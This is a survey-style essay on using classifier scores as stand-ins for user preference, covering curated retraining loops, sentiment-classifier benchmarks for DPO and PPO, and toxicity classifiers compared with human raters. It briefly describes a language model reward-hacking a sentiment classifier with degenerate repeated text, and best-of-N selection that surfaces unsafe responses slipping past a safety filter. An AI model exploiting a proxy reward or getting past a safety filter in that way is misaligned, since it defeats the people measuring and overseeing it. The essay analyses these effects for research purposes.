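# Classifier-derived rewards as stand-ins for user preference in generative-model experiments

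## What a classifier-derived reward is and what it could be valid for

Researchers who study generative models often need to know which outputs users would prefer. Asking users takes time and money, and in an experiment that retrains a model ten times, researchers would have to ask them again in every round. Many use a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, as a stand-in. They turn its output into a reward, which is a number for each image or text, where higher means more preferred.

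*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people pick their favourite outputs from a model and those favourites become training data for the next model. Users of the image service Midjourney do something like this when they see four images for a prompt and ask for a larger version of one. The experiment used an image classifier in place of users. The classifier sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, and the researchers used its probability for "airplane", a class they picked arbitrarily, as the users' preference. They retrained the model on the winning images, round after round, until airplanes had crowded out the other nine classes.

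The arbitrary choice of airplanes did no harm in this experiment, which wasn't meant to show what people like. A classifier-derived reward can mislead when the classifier seems a more plausible judge of taste and the researcher uses it to draw conclusions about users. How well such a reward supports a conclusion depends on how the researcher built it and what the conclusion is.

### From class probabilities to a choice

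For each image x, the classifier returns ten class probabilities that add up to 1, with π_i(x) the probability of class i (Ferbach and colleagues write q_i). The hard label and confidence are cruder summaries of these probabilities. The hard label, I(x), is the number of the most probable class, so it leaves out how sure the classifier was. Confidence is the probability of that class, without any record of which class it is.

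A reward, r(x), can be any function of these quantities that the researcher chooses. Ferbach and colleagues tried two: the airplane probability and the confidence, each multiplied by a constant γ. Another researcher might give 1 to every image with the hard label "frog" and 0 to the rest. An example with two invented images shows how much this choice matters.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
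| Airplane probability | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Hard label | 0 (airplane) | 6 (frog) |
| Confidence | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Reward from airplane probability, γ = 5 | 2.75 | 0.10 |
| Reward from confidence, γ = 5 | 2.75 | 4.85 |

The classifier and the images stay the same, yet the first reward favours A and the second favours B.

To get from rewards to a selection, most of these experiments use a choice rule from mathematical psychology, which goes by the names Bradley-Terry (for two candidates) and Luce (for any number). Given K candidates, the probability of picking candidate x_k is

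P(x_k) = e^r(x_k) / [e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K)]

With two candidates, the chance of picking each one depends only on the difference between their rewards. Each has a 50% chance if the rewards are equal, and if they differ by 1, the candidate with the higher reward is picked with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. In the table, simulated users with the airplane reward pick image A 93% of the time, and those with the confidence reward pick image B 89% of the time. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, a candidate whose reward is 1 higher than the other three, which are tied, is picked 48% of the time, compared with 25% if users picked at random.

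Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to both candidates' rewards therefore does not change either one's chance of winning. Multiplying the rewards by a constant γ can change it considerably. A class probability cannot exceed 1, so without γ, an image classified with certainty as an airplane would beat one classified with certainty as a frog only 73% of the time. With γ = 5, it wins more than 99% of the time. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, call the same constant τ and describe it as the sharpness of user choice. The classifier does not determine its value, so the researcher chooses how decisive the simulated users are, which also sets how fast everything downstream happens.

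### The retraining loop

Curation means selecting some of a model's outputs, by people or by a reward, to train the next model. A retraining loop repeats this: generate, curate, train, and start again with the new model. Often the researcher also mixes in data from a fixed reference set, such as the original photographs. The real-data share, s, is the part of each round's training data that comes from this set. If the model is flexible enough to reproduce its training data exactly, one line describes a round:

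p_next = s · p_ref + (1 − s) · C(p_now)

Here p_now and p_next are the distributions of outputs before and after the round, p_ref is the distribution of the reference data, and C(p_now) is the distribution of the outputs that survive curation. Papers express the share of real data, s, differently. Ferbach and colleagues use a weight λ, with s = 1/(1 + λ), so λ = ½ means two-thirds real data. Wei and colleagues use η for the synthetic share, so s = 1 − η.

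Suppose a model makes equal numbers of airplanes and frogs, every airplane has a reward 1 higher than every frog, and each curated image is chosen from a pair. A quarter of the pairs contain two airplanes, so an airplane is always chosen. Half the pairs are mixed, and an airplane is chosen from 73% of those. Airplanes therefore make up 62% of the curated images. With no real data in training, the next model makes 62% airplanes, the one after it 72%, then 82%, and after ten rounds more than 99%. If half of each round's training data instead comes from a reference set with equal numbers of both, the airplane share still rises but levels off at 61%.

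In this literature, "drift" means either change over rounds in what the model produces (as in the toy case) or change over rounds in what users want. "Collapse" means that a model's outputs concentrate on a small part of what it could first produce. Drift and collapse both need an exact measure before anyone can compare results. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, learned this while reproducing a published simulation of whether recommender systems make users behave more alike. The original code paired similar users according to the algorithm's own changing estimate of their tastes. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired them by their true tastes, a difference of one line among hundreds. With the original measure, every recommender made users more alike than an ideal recommender would, but when users were paired by true tastes, two of the algorithms made them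 less alike.

### Neighbouring kinds of reward

To train a preference model, researchers show people two outputs for the same prompt, record which one they pick, and adjust the reward until the choice rule makes the recorded picks as probable as possible. In Rafailov and colleagues' notation, the fit maximises the average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ converts the reward gap into a choice probability (a gap of 1 gives 73%). They note that this is itself a classification problem. A classifier-derived reward therefore differs in its training data, not its type of model, because its classifier never learned from people's preferences between outputs. An image classifier learns what pictures show. A sentiment classifier learns whether a passage sounds positive, but a reader may well prefer a negative one. The two rewards also differ in scale. A preference model's scale comes from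 the data, since consistent choices produce large gaps, whereas the researcher sets the scale of a classifier-derived reward by choosing γ.

Some experiments fall between classifier-derived rewards and learned preference models. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) assumes "a user group that prefers positive sentiment completions". A sentiment classifier determines which of two texts this group prefers, and a reward model then learns from the resulting pairs. The reward model has the form of a learned preference model, but every preference it learned from came from the classifier, so it belongs with the classifier-derived rewards.

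A rule, such as scoring text by its length, is simpler than either. In a toy experiment with points in a plane, Ferbach and colleagues used a reward that falls with distance from a chosen centre. It is easy to see what a rule favours. This is harder with a classifier, because a network that learned to recognise airplanes may also respond to blue backgrounds, even if it is accurate. The classifier in the airplane experiment labels 92% of its test images correctly, but its accuracy at naming objects does not measure taste.

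Data from people do not guarantee a good reward either. Ferbach and colleagues cite the documentation of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of human ratings of generated images. According to that documentation, the raters were a narrow group, mostly from rich Western countries. A reward trained on their ratings therefore reflects that group's taste.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did, because their tests are meant to measure traits, such as proneness to anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such a trait a construct, an attribute that the researcher postulates and assumes the test reflects. They recommend studying construct validity whenever no available criterion fully captures the quality being measured.

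People's choices are strong evidence about their preferences, which puts preference in a better position than many constructs. (*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), for instance, leaves out comparison with a known standard because its constructs have none.) But choices still need interpretation. A Midjourney user who enlarges an image may love it, or may want a closer look at a botched hand. Cronbach and Meehl give a similar example, in which a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. They doubt that such a rating deserves more trust than the test it is supposed to check.

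Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Likewise, the validity of a reward is the degree to which it supports the particular conclusion that a researcher draws from it. We therefore can't say whether the airplane reward is valid until someone names a conclusion. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, build their framework for evaluating AI systems around a similar concern, that people often use benchmark scores to support much broader claims than the scores justify.

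Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas into computer science. They separate a construct from its operationalization, the concrete procedure that produces the numbers, and they insist that validity comes in degrees. They distinguish seven aspects of it. Four translate directly into questions about a reward:

- Content validity: does the reward cover everything that makes people prefer one output to another, and leave out what is irrelevant?
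- Convergent validity: does it order outputs in the same way as a measure of preference that has already passed such tests?
- Discriminant validity: does it vary with something else, such as the kind of object in the picture, more than preference itself does?
- Predictive validity: does a higher reward predict things that played no part in building it, such as which of four images a user enlarges?

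The airplane reward fails the content question too obviously to mislead anyone. The confidence reward is more misleading. Ferbach and colleagues observe that the classifier's confidence differs systematically between classes, so the reward favours some kinds of object over others, even though its formula mentions no class and one could read it as a taste for clear, recognisable pictures. If the reward is supposed to represent that taste, this is a failure of discriminant validity.

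Jacobs and Wallach give an example in which the same sort of failure did real damage. Some American health programmes used predicted care costs as a proxy to find the patients with the greatest care needs. But Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected for extra help were Black. Checking one cost-based model against another would not have exposed the error. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure creates a false sense of security. This applies to rewards too, since two sentiment classifiers that agree may simply share a mistake. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's scheme to language models that grade other models' outputs, another common substitute for human judgment.

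A reward can have predictive validity without resembling preference at all. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but who may still use a block test if it predicts something that matters on the job. Similarly, if airplane probability predicted which images people keep, a researcher could use it for that purpose.

### Three uses

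Experiments with classifier-derived rewards are mostly used to illustrate a theorem, rank training methods, or predict the effects real users would have. Each use requires very different things of the reward.

Illustrating a theorem demands the least of a reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove, roughly, that if curation follows the choice rule with a fixed and bounded reward, the average reward keeps rising. The proof does not depend on what the reward measures, and neither did the arithmetic of the toy case above. To illustrate the theorem, a researcher needs a reward that a computer can calculate and that differs between outputs. Agreement with people's preferences would not improve the illustration. The experiment can test whether the result still holds for a real neural network, which learns from finitely many images and copies them imperfectly. Winecoff and colleagues defend a similar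 kind of unrealism by citing Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods, which bears little resemblance to a real city but still shows that one simple preference about neighbours is enough to produce segregation.

Ranking training methods is a more demanding use of a classifier-derived reward. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether their new method, DPO, trains language models on preferences better than PPO, the established reinforcement-learning method. In one experiment the models had to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier both labelled the training pairs and scored the results. They call this classifier the "ground-truth reward function", which is reasonable within the experiment, and add that no one knows the true function in the real world. Because they knew the function here, they could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for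 a given departure from the starting model, and DPO gained more. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) compares a family of training methods in the same way.

For this purpose, it matters little whether readers like cheerful reviews, as long as the methods rank in the same order under human judgment as under the classifier. The main threat to that is probably noise. The classifier's labels always favor the text with the higher positive probability, but human labels are less consistent. When Rafailov and colleagues had volunteers compare summaries, two people judging the same pair agreed 65% of the time in one comparison and 87% in another. A method that handles contradictory labels badly could still perform very well on the classifier's consistent ones. In this case the ranking held up, with people preferring DPO's summaries to PPO's 58%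 of the time, but it took a separate study with human judges to establish that.

Predicting the effects real users would have is the most demanding use. Winecoff and colleagues describe a physical model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to test a proposed dam. The engineers wanted to know what would happen to the actual bay, so they calibrated the model's flows with measurements from the bay. A simulated user population likewise needs to be calibrated with measurements from real users before it can be used for forecasting. The relevant standard is external validity, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* defines as the extent to which findings generalise across contexts or settings.

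Researchers can slip into this third use without saying so. Ferbach and colleagues call their experiments illustrative, but after the confidence reward had made the mix of classes more and more uneven, they wrote that biases "may emerge or strengthen" on a filtered internet. The hedge is appropriate, and part of the inference is sound. If people's selections consistently favour something, and models train on those selections, the theorem gives a reason to expect more of it. But the experiment cannot show which biases would grow or how quickly, because both depend on the reward, which here came from an object classifier. The researchers list the effect of the particular reward as a question for future work.

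A forecast also depends on assumptions beyond those about the reward: that people choose roughly as the choice rule describes, that the simulated curators resemble the people who actually select images, and that preferences stay fixed while the model changes. Wei and colleagues list four earlier studies of curated retraining, all of which kept preferences fixed, and they drop that assumption.

Even good agreement with people on single outputs would not be enough to show that the reward is valid, because the loop compounds small errors. In the example of airplanes and frogs, if users do not care which they get but the reward favours airplanes by 0.1, the airplane wins 52.5% of the time in a mixed pair. A modest study with human judges could easily miss a bias that small. After ten rounds without real data, 62% of the images are airplanes. If half the data is real, the proportion of airplanes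 never gets much above 51%.

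## Sentiment classifiers as simulated readers

Experiments on text often use a sentiment classifier as a stand-in for a reader. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used one to test a method before hiring people for it. In that method, people pick the best of several outputs, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning adjusts a language model until it writes text that the reward model scores highly. The researchers wanted to know how many picks this takes and how close the final model comes to the best one possible. They couldn't measure the second with real people, because they didn't know the reward behind people's picks.

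### The mock labeller

Ziegler and colleagues trained a small classifier on Amazon reviews, half positive and half negative. They used its log odds, ln[π_pos / (1 − π_pos)], as the reward, where π_pos is the probability of the positive class. Log odds are 0 when that probability is 50% and 4.6 when it is 99%, and they have no upper limit. The language model, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, continued short book excerpts by 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). A mock "human" compared continuations and always picked the one with the highest reward. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 of these picks achieved nearly as much reward as training directly on the classifier's scores.

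If nothing restrains it, a language model trained this way drifts towards whatever text the classifier happens to score highest. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the restraint, their model wrote strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and its average score corresponded to a 99.97% probability of being positive. The usual restraint is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the model it started as:

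KL = the average of ln[p_new(x) / p_start(x)] over texts x that the new model writes

Here p_new(x) and p_start(x) are the probabilities that the new and starting models give to the same text. If the two models are identical, the KL divergence is 0. Suppose half of the starting model's continuations are positive, and the new model writes only those, in the same proportions as before. Each is now twice as probable, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 8 in the mock experiment, at which a typical continuation from the new model is about 3,000 times as probable as it was under the starting model.

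Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the researcher chooses β. The best possible solution has a simple form:

p_best(x) is proportional to p_start(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

Because Ziegler and colleagues knew r, they could estimate this ideal model by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting each by e^(r/β). Their trained models fell well short of the ideal after 2 million practice continuations, the number used in their main experiments, but much longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only for small divergences, since a model far from the starting one writes texts that the starting one would almost never produce. Within that range, researchers can use it to tell a failure of the training procedure from a failure of the reward, which they can't do with human labels alone.

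### What human labellers picked

The researchers next replaced the mock labeller with people, who made 5,000 picks from sets of four continuations, and compared the model trained on those picks with the model trained on the classifier. Three labellers judged the two models' continuations for each of 1,024 book excerpts. The majority preferred the human-trained model's continuation in 77% of cases and the classifier-trained model's in 23%.

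This is a poor result for the classifier, but it does not show which text the labellers would rather read. They were told to choose "the most positive and happy continuation", considering the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to reject sexually explicit or offensive text however cheerful it was. The classifier therefore lost on sentiment, which it was built to measure. A likely reason is that it had learned sentiment from product reviews and was now judging fiction. In one sample, the classifier-trained model had a character exclaim "I love this whole room", as a satisfied hotel guest might. For the same scene, the human-trained model had two characters smiling at each other.

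The 77% probably overstates the gap, because labellers from the same company supplied the training preferences and judged the comparison. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a model can learn its labellers' quirks and then be rated higher for matching them. They also had no estimate of how much the results would vary between training runs.

The labellers were also far less consistent than the mock human. When two of them chose the best of four continuations, they agreed 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time.

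### The film-review benchmark

Later experiments moved from fiction to film reviews, using a public collection of 50,000 IMDb reviews, each labelled positive or negative. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) included these reviews in a benchmark for reinforcement learning, where a model receives part of a review and has to complete it positively. They describe the sentiment classifier as an "automated proxy of human preference", but they also use GPT-2 to measure how predictable the completion is, as a rough check on whether it reads like natural language. Without the KL penalty, their models easily earned high rewards and wrote less natural text.

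Rafailov and colleagues set up the task in the form that many later papers follow. They fine-tuned a larger GPT-2 on IMDb reviews and prompted it with openings of 2 to 8 tokens. The model generated four completions for each of 25,000 openings, giving six possible pairs per opening and up to 150,000 pairs in total. In each pair, the winner was the completion that SiEBERT, a large public sentiment classifier, rated more likely to be positive.

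Rafailov and colleagues compared training methods by plotting average reward against KL divergence. They trained 22 models with different methods and different strengths of restraint, and measured both quantities every 100 steps. Their method, DPO, achieved more reward than PPO at every divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's actual scores, although DPO was trained only on which text had won each pair. That version of PPO didn't use a learned reward model, so its shortfall must have come from the optimisation. Without a known reward, they could not have ruled out errors in the reward model as the cause.

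They chose the larger models because the default ones wrote poor text and gave rewards that were "somewhat inaccurate". This criticism is odd, because a reward that serves as ground truth is accurate by definition. They must have had another standard in mind, presumably their own reading of the texts. They seem to have wanted the classifier to get sentiment right, even though the comparison of algorithms did not strictly require it.

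Later papers could reuse the task cheaply, since the reviews and classifiers are public. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), which keeps both the larger GPT-2 and SiEBERT, one DPO training run took between several minutes and about an hour. Other papers use the task for quite different methods:

- Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, modify DPO to take account of how much better the winning text is.
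- Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose a method that tolerates some wrong assumptions about how people choose.
- *PITA* (2025) steers a model while it writes, without retraining it.
- *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) trains a reward model that can reject every candidate as not good enough.
- *dFlowGRPO* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to discrete flow models, an alternative to language models that write one token after another.

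Numbers from these papers are hard to compare. Rafailov and colleagues sum the KL divergence over a whole text, while *PITA* reports it per token. Even within one paper, a higher reward may only mean that the model was allowed to diverge more. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026), which steers models by altering their internal activations, reports a reward of 0.9155 at a per-token divergence of 0.0238 for one version of its method, and 0.9626 at 0.0432 for another. It rightly draws no conclusion from such pairs about which version is better at equal divergence.

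### One classifier, several rewards

The papers also turn the classifier's output into a reward in different ways.

| Work | Reward | How the simulated reader uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Log odds of "positive" | Always picks the higher |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Probability of "positive" | Always picks the higher |
| Amini and colleagues | Probability, plus 1 if the text counts as positive | Always picks the higher; the gap also enters training |
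| Xu and colleagues | Log odds of "positive" | Picks at random by the choice rule |
| *PITA* | The classifier's raw output for "positive" | Always picks the higher |
| *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* | Probability, rescaled to run from −1 to 1 | Picks at random, and may reject both texts |
| *dFlowGRPO* | Probability of a target sentiment, plus the share of distinct words | Makes no picks; the model trains on the reward directly |

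Suppose three completions, A, B and C, have positive-sentiment probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.99. Their log odds are −0.20, 0.20 and 4.60. Under the shifted reward of Amini and colleagues, A counts as negative and gets 0.45, while B and C count as positive and get 1.55 and 1.99. The next table shows the effect of each reward. The last column gives the shares of A, B and C that the ideal model would write if the starting model wrote all three equally often and β were 1.

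| Reward | B beats A (choice rule) | C beats B (choice rule) | Shares of A, B and C after direct optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 52% | 61% | 26.2%, 28.9%, 44.9% |
| Log odds | 60% | 99% | 0.8%, 1.2%, 98.0% |
| Shifted probability | 75% | 61% | 11.5%, 34.7%, 53.8% |

All three rewards put the texts in the same order. A simulated reader who always picks the higher score therefore makes the same picks under all three, and a method that learns only from the picks produces the same model. Rafailov and colleagues could have labelled their pairs with any of the three without changing what DPO learned. The choice could have changed the results of their version of PPO that trained on actual scores, and they normalised its rewards, among other adjustments, to improve its performance.

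If a simulated reader never makes a mistake, its choices show which sample in a pair scores higher, but not by how much. Once a reward model orders every pair correctly, scaling up the differences between its rewards always improves the fit slightly, so the data do not determine the reward's scale. Ziegler and colleagues set the scale by normalising the learned reward to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

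When choices are random, the gaps between scores affect how often each text wins. With log odds, the reader nearly always prefers C to B and is less sure about B and A. With the shifted reward, B against A is the clearer choice because they fall on either side of 0.5, even though the classifier barely distinguishes them. The scale of the scores can also make labels far noisier, even when the classifier's probabilities are the same. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and takes the highest, which is equivalent to the choice rule if the noise has its standard spread. In that case, leaving aside the option to reject both, a text with a positive probability of 0.99 beats one with 0.01 in 88% of comparisons under the shifted reward and 99.99% under log odds.

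The size of a reward gap can affect training even when it does not affect which output is picked. Amini and colleagues require the trained model to favour the winner by a margin, which they set to the logarithm of the reward gap. Under their shifted reward, the margin is 0.10 for B over A and −0.82 for C over B, so training pushes harder on the pair that the classifier scores almost equally. With plain probabilities, the margins would be −2.30 and −0.82, so training would push harder on C over B. They did not test this difference, but they varied the function that turns gaps into margins. Reaching a reward of about 0.8 took a KL divergence of 0.4 with the logarithm and about 1 with the raw gap.

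Direct optimisation depends on the gaps too, because the ideal model multiplies each text's starting probability by e^(r/β). Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves this model unchanged. Multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so an experiment that tries many values of β will trace the same curve. No choice of β can undo a change in the relative sizes of the gaps. If we pick β separately for each reward so that C always makes up 80% of the output, A's share is 8% with probabilities, 9% with log odds and 0.6% with the shifted reward.

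The same problem affects the scoring of finished models. Suppose one model always writes texts like B, and another writes texts like A half the time and texts like C the other half. The second has the higher average probability (0.72 against 0.55) and the higher average log odds (2.20 against 0.20), but the first has the higher average shifted reward (1.55 against 1.22). A paper's choice of formula can therefore affect which method looks better, even if the classifier, the texts and the training labels are the same.

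*PITA*'s reward may not rank texts in the same order as its classifier's positive probability. The classifier produces one raw score for "positive" and one for "negative", and the probability depends on the difference between them, but *PITA* uses only the positive score. A text with scores of 3 and 1 would get a higher reward than one with scores of 2 and −2, although their positive probabilities are 88% and 98%.

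Researchers disagree about how much the spacing between rewards matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because rescaling the reward without changing the order won't affect the results of optimisation. This is true when optimisation means generating several responses and keeping the best one, but not when it means training with a KL penalty, as the last column of the table shows. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses this effect, transforming the reward so that improving an already good response counts for less. *InfAlign* (2024) removes it by replacing each reward with a calibrated one based on where the response ranks among the starting model's outputs. Any increasing rescaling of the original reward then gives the same result, and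 A, B and C would be evenly spaced under all three rewards, though that spacing is also a choice not based on readers' judgments.

### Whether readers want positive reviews

People read film reviews mainly to find out whether a film is worth seeing, and praise for a bad film doesn't help them. The benchmark cannot account for this, because an opening of 2 to 8 tokens rarely establishes which film the review is about or what the reviewer thought of it. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* goes further and builds its pairs from the beginnings of negative reviews, so its simulated reader usually prefers the completion that does more to reverse the reviewer's verdict. It also treats a positive probability of 0.5 as the line between acceptable and unacceptable text, although a classifier may score a good, balanced review near 0.5.

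Some researchers add terms to the reward for qualities they think sentiment leaves out. In *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the reward for one simulated group of readers includes brevity as well as sentiment. *dFlowGRPO* adds the share of distinct words, to discourage repetition. Training raised its combined reward from 1.52 to 1.987 out of a possible 2, so on average at least 98.7% of the words in a completion must have been distinct. Ordinary English repeats words like "the" and "a" within a few lines, so the extra term biases the reward against normal prose.

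The usual reply, that the task was designed to compare algorithms, is mostly right about what the researchers intended. Ziegler and colleagues call their reward "somewhat artificial", and Rafailov and colleagues present theirs as a controlled test before moving on to summaries and dialogue.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* reports that its method for choosing which pairs to label beat random selection on film reviews, with a "win rate" of 60 to 40. The same sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs and scored this test, so the result shows that the method recovers the classifier's ordering from fewer labels. That is useful to know, but the term "win rate" can obscure the fact that no readers were asked which reviews they preferred.

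The ranking of methods still has to hold for people, though, and simulated readers are easier to learn from in other ways besides being consistent. A single fixed score makes their preferences transitive, so if they tend to prefer C to B and B to A, they also tend to prefer C to A. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that human preferences often violate this and other assumptions of the choice rule. A benchmark built on one score cannot show how well a method works when preferences violate those assumptions.

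The evidence is mixed on whether rankings based on sentiment classifiers carry over to other tasks and judges. DPO's advantage over PPO held when human judges compared summaries. The version of DPO by Amini and colleagues did much better than the original on film reviews, supplying between 66% and 100% of the best trade-offs between reward and divergence, depending on the amount of data. On summaries, with the language model GPT-4 as judge, it won between 48% and 62% of direct comparisons, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the writing.

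Ziegler and colleagues, using human labels, found a clearer case of a sentiment result that did not carry over to summarization. They compared offline collection, where people judge only the original model's outputs, with online collection, where people keep judging new outputs as the model changes. The two methods tied at 50% on positive continuations, but labellers preferred the online model's summaries in about 65% of cases on each of two datasets. The summary results were noisy, and labellers tended to reward models for copying whole sentences. Still, a researcher who had tested only on sentiment would have had no reason to choose online collection.

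## Toxicity classifiers compared with human raters

Researchers have checked toxicity classifiers against people more thoroughly than sentiment classifiers, because companies rely on them to keep offensive text out of products. For years the standard one was Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw trained it on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, which it defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind lowered the Perspective scores of language-model text almost as far as they would go, then asked people to rate the text.

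### Filters, steering and rewards

The team started with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters, small by today's standards, and used toxicity classifiers in three ways:

- **Filtering the training data.** They removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- **Filtering outputs.** The model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt and stopped at the first with a toxicity probability below 0.01. If none qualified, the researchers kept the one with the lowest probability. They used a separate classifier for this, so that Perspective would not grade its own selections.
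- **Steering.** A method called PPLM trains a small classifier on the language model's internal activations. While the model writes, PPLM shifts those activations in the direction that lowers the predicted toxicity, and limits the KL divergence from what the model would otherwise have written.

A researcher can also turn the toxicity probability, π_tox(x), into a reward, usually 1 − π_tox(x), and train the model on it with reinforcement learning. Unlike filtering outputs, this training changes what the model tends to write.

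### Scores before and after

The test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model continued each opening 25 times, and the table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 on Perspective. Because one high-scoring continuation is enough for an opening to count, these figures are much higher than the share of individual continuations that Perspective scores as toxic.

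| Intervention | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Both filters and steering | 8% | 1% | 0% |

At least three people rated each of 300 continuations from every version of the model, and the researchers oversampled continuations with high Perspective scores. After correcting for the oversampling, average human ratings fell along with Perspective's, and the model versions came out in largely the same order on both measures. The classifier was therefore a reasonable guide to whether an intervention had reduced toxicity.

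Perspective was much worse at identifying which of the remaining texts were toxic. Welbl and colleagues report that among continuations it scored above 0.75, its average score stayed around 0.85 however strong the intervention, while the average human rating dropped to near zero. Most of these texts were false alarms. With all three interventions combined, only 3 of the sampled texts fell in the top band of scores, so that result means little by itself, but the gap between Perspective's scores and human ratings also widened across the weaker interventions.

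The evidence that agreement fell overall is weaker. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if people and the classifier put texts in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.49 for the original model, 0.30 after the strictest data filter and 0.17 with both filters. But it was 0.59 with steering alone and 0.49 with all three interventions. People also disagreed with each other, for example over sarcasm or news-style reports of violence.

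### Why errors collect in what remains

A classifier can produce this pattern without getting any worse. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones, and is applied to 10,000 texts from a model before and after detoxification.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 1,000 | 10 |
| Toxic texts flagged | 900 | 9 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 180 | 200 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 83% | 4% |
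| Share of all texts classified correctly | 97% | 98% |

Detoxification removes most of the toxic texts but leaves the classifier at least as many harmless ones to flag by mistake. The classifier's overall accuracy rises slightly because harmless texts are easier to classify, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would see no problem.

High overall agreement can hide a classifier's errors when unsafe responses are rare. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) compares a safety classifier with two human annotators before and after an edit to a language model. Before the edit, the classifier flagged 84 English responses as unsafe and the annotators flagged 88. Afterwards, the classifier flagged 7 and the annotators 3, so at most three of the classifier's seven flags were correct. Yet agreement over all responses was 96% both times. The paper takes such figures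 as evidence that its evaluation is reliable. They do support the conclusion that the edit made the model much safer, but the classifier would be unreliable for comparing two methods that both leave only a few flagged responses.

Perspective's scores are especially easy to misread when toxic text is rare. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic. Suppose nine of every ten texts scoring 0.9 in such a dataset are toxic. If only 1% of a model's texts are toxic, there are 99 harmless texts for each toxic one, rather than one for each. A score of 0.9 would then go to 99 harmless texts for every 9 toxic ones, so only about 8% of the texts with that score would be toxic.

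Selecting texts with the classifier itself leaves a different kind of error. If we discard everything the invented classifier flags in the first batch, we remove 900 toxic texts and keep the 100 it missed. If we then use it to score the remaining texts, it flags none of them. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found 29 that filtered training data with it and 61 that evaluated language models with it. They warn that using the same tool for both hides its errors. Welbl and colleagues avoided this problem with their output filter but not with their data filter. They chose Perspective for the data filter because it most closely matched the target of the evaluation.

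Selecting among the responses that pass a classifier can make its rare misses common. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a system that samples N responses, discards those a safety model rejects, and returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of all samples are unsafe responses that pass the filter and have a higher reward than any safe response could get. The system returns one of them whenever the N samples include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N, or 63% with 100 samples and 99% with 500.

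The danger depends on unsafe responses having the highest rewards, which need not be true. A limit on how far selection can depart from the filtered samples also helps. Wachi and colleagues measure this departure with a coefficient C, the average factor by which selection has raised the probability of the responses it returns. If a share κ of the filtered samples is unsafe, the unsafe share after selection can differ from κ by at most

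√[(C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ)]

With κ = 1% and C = 2, at most 11% of the returned responses are unsafe, however many samples the system draws. The limit can't remove unsafe responses that the filter has let through.

### Text by and about minority groups

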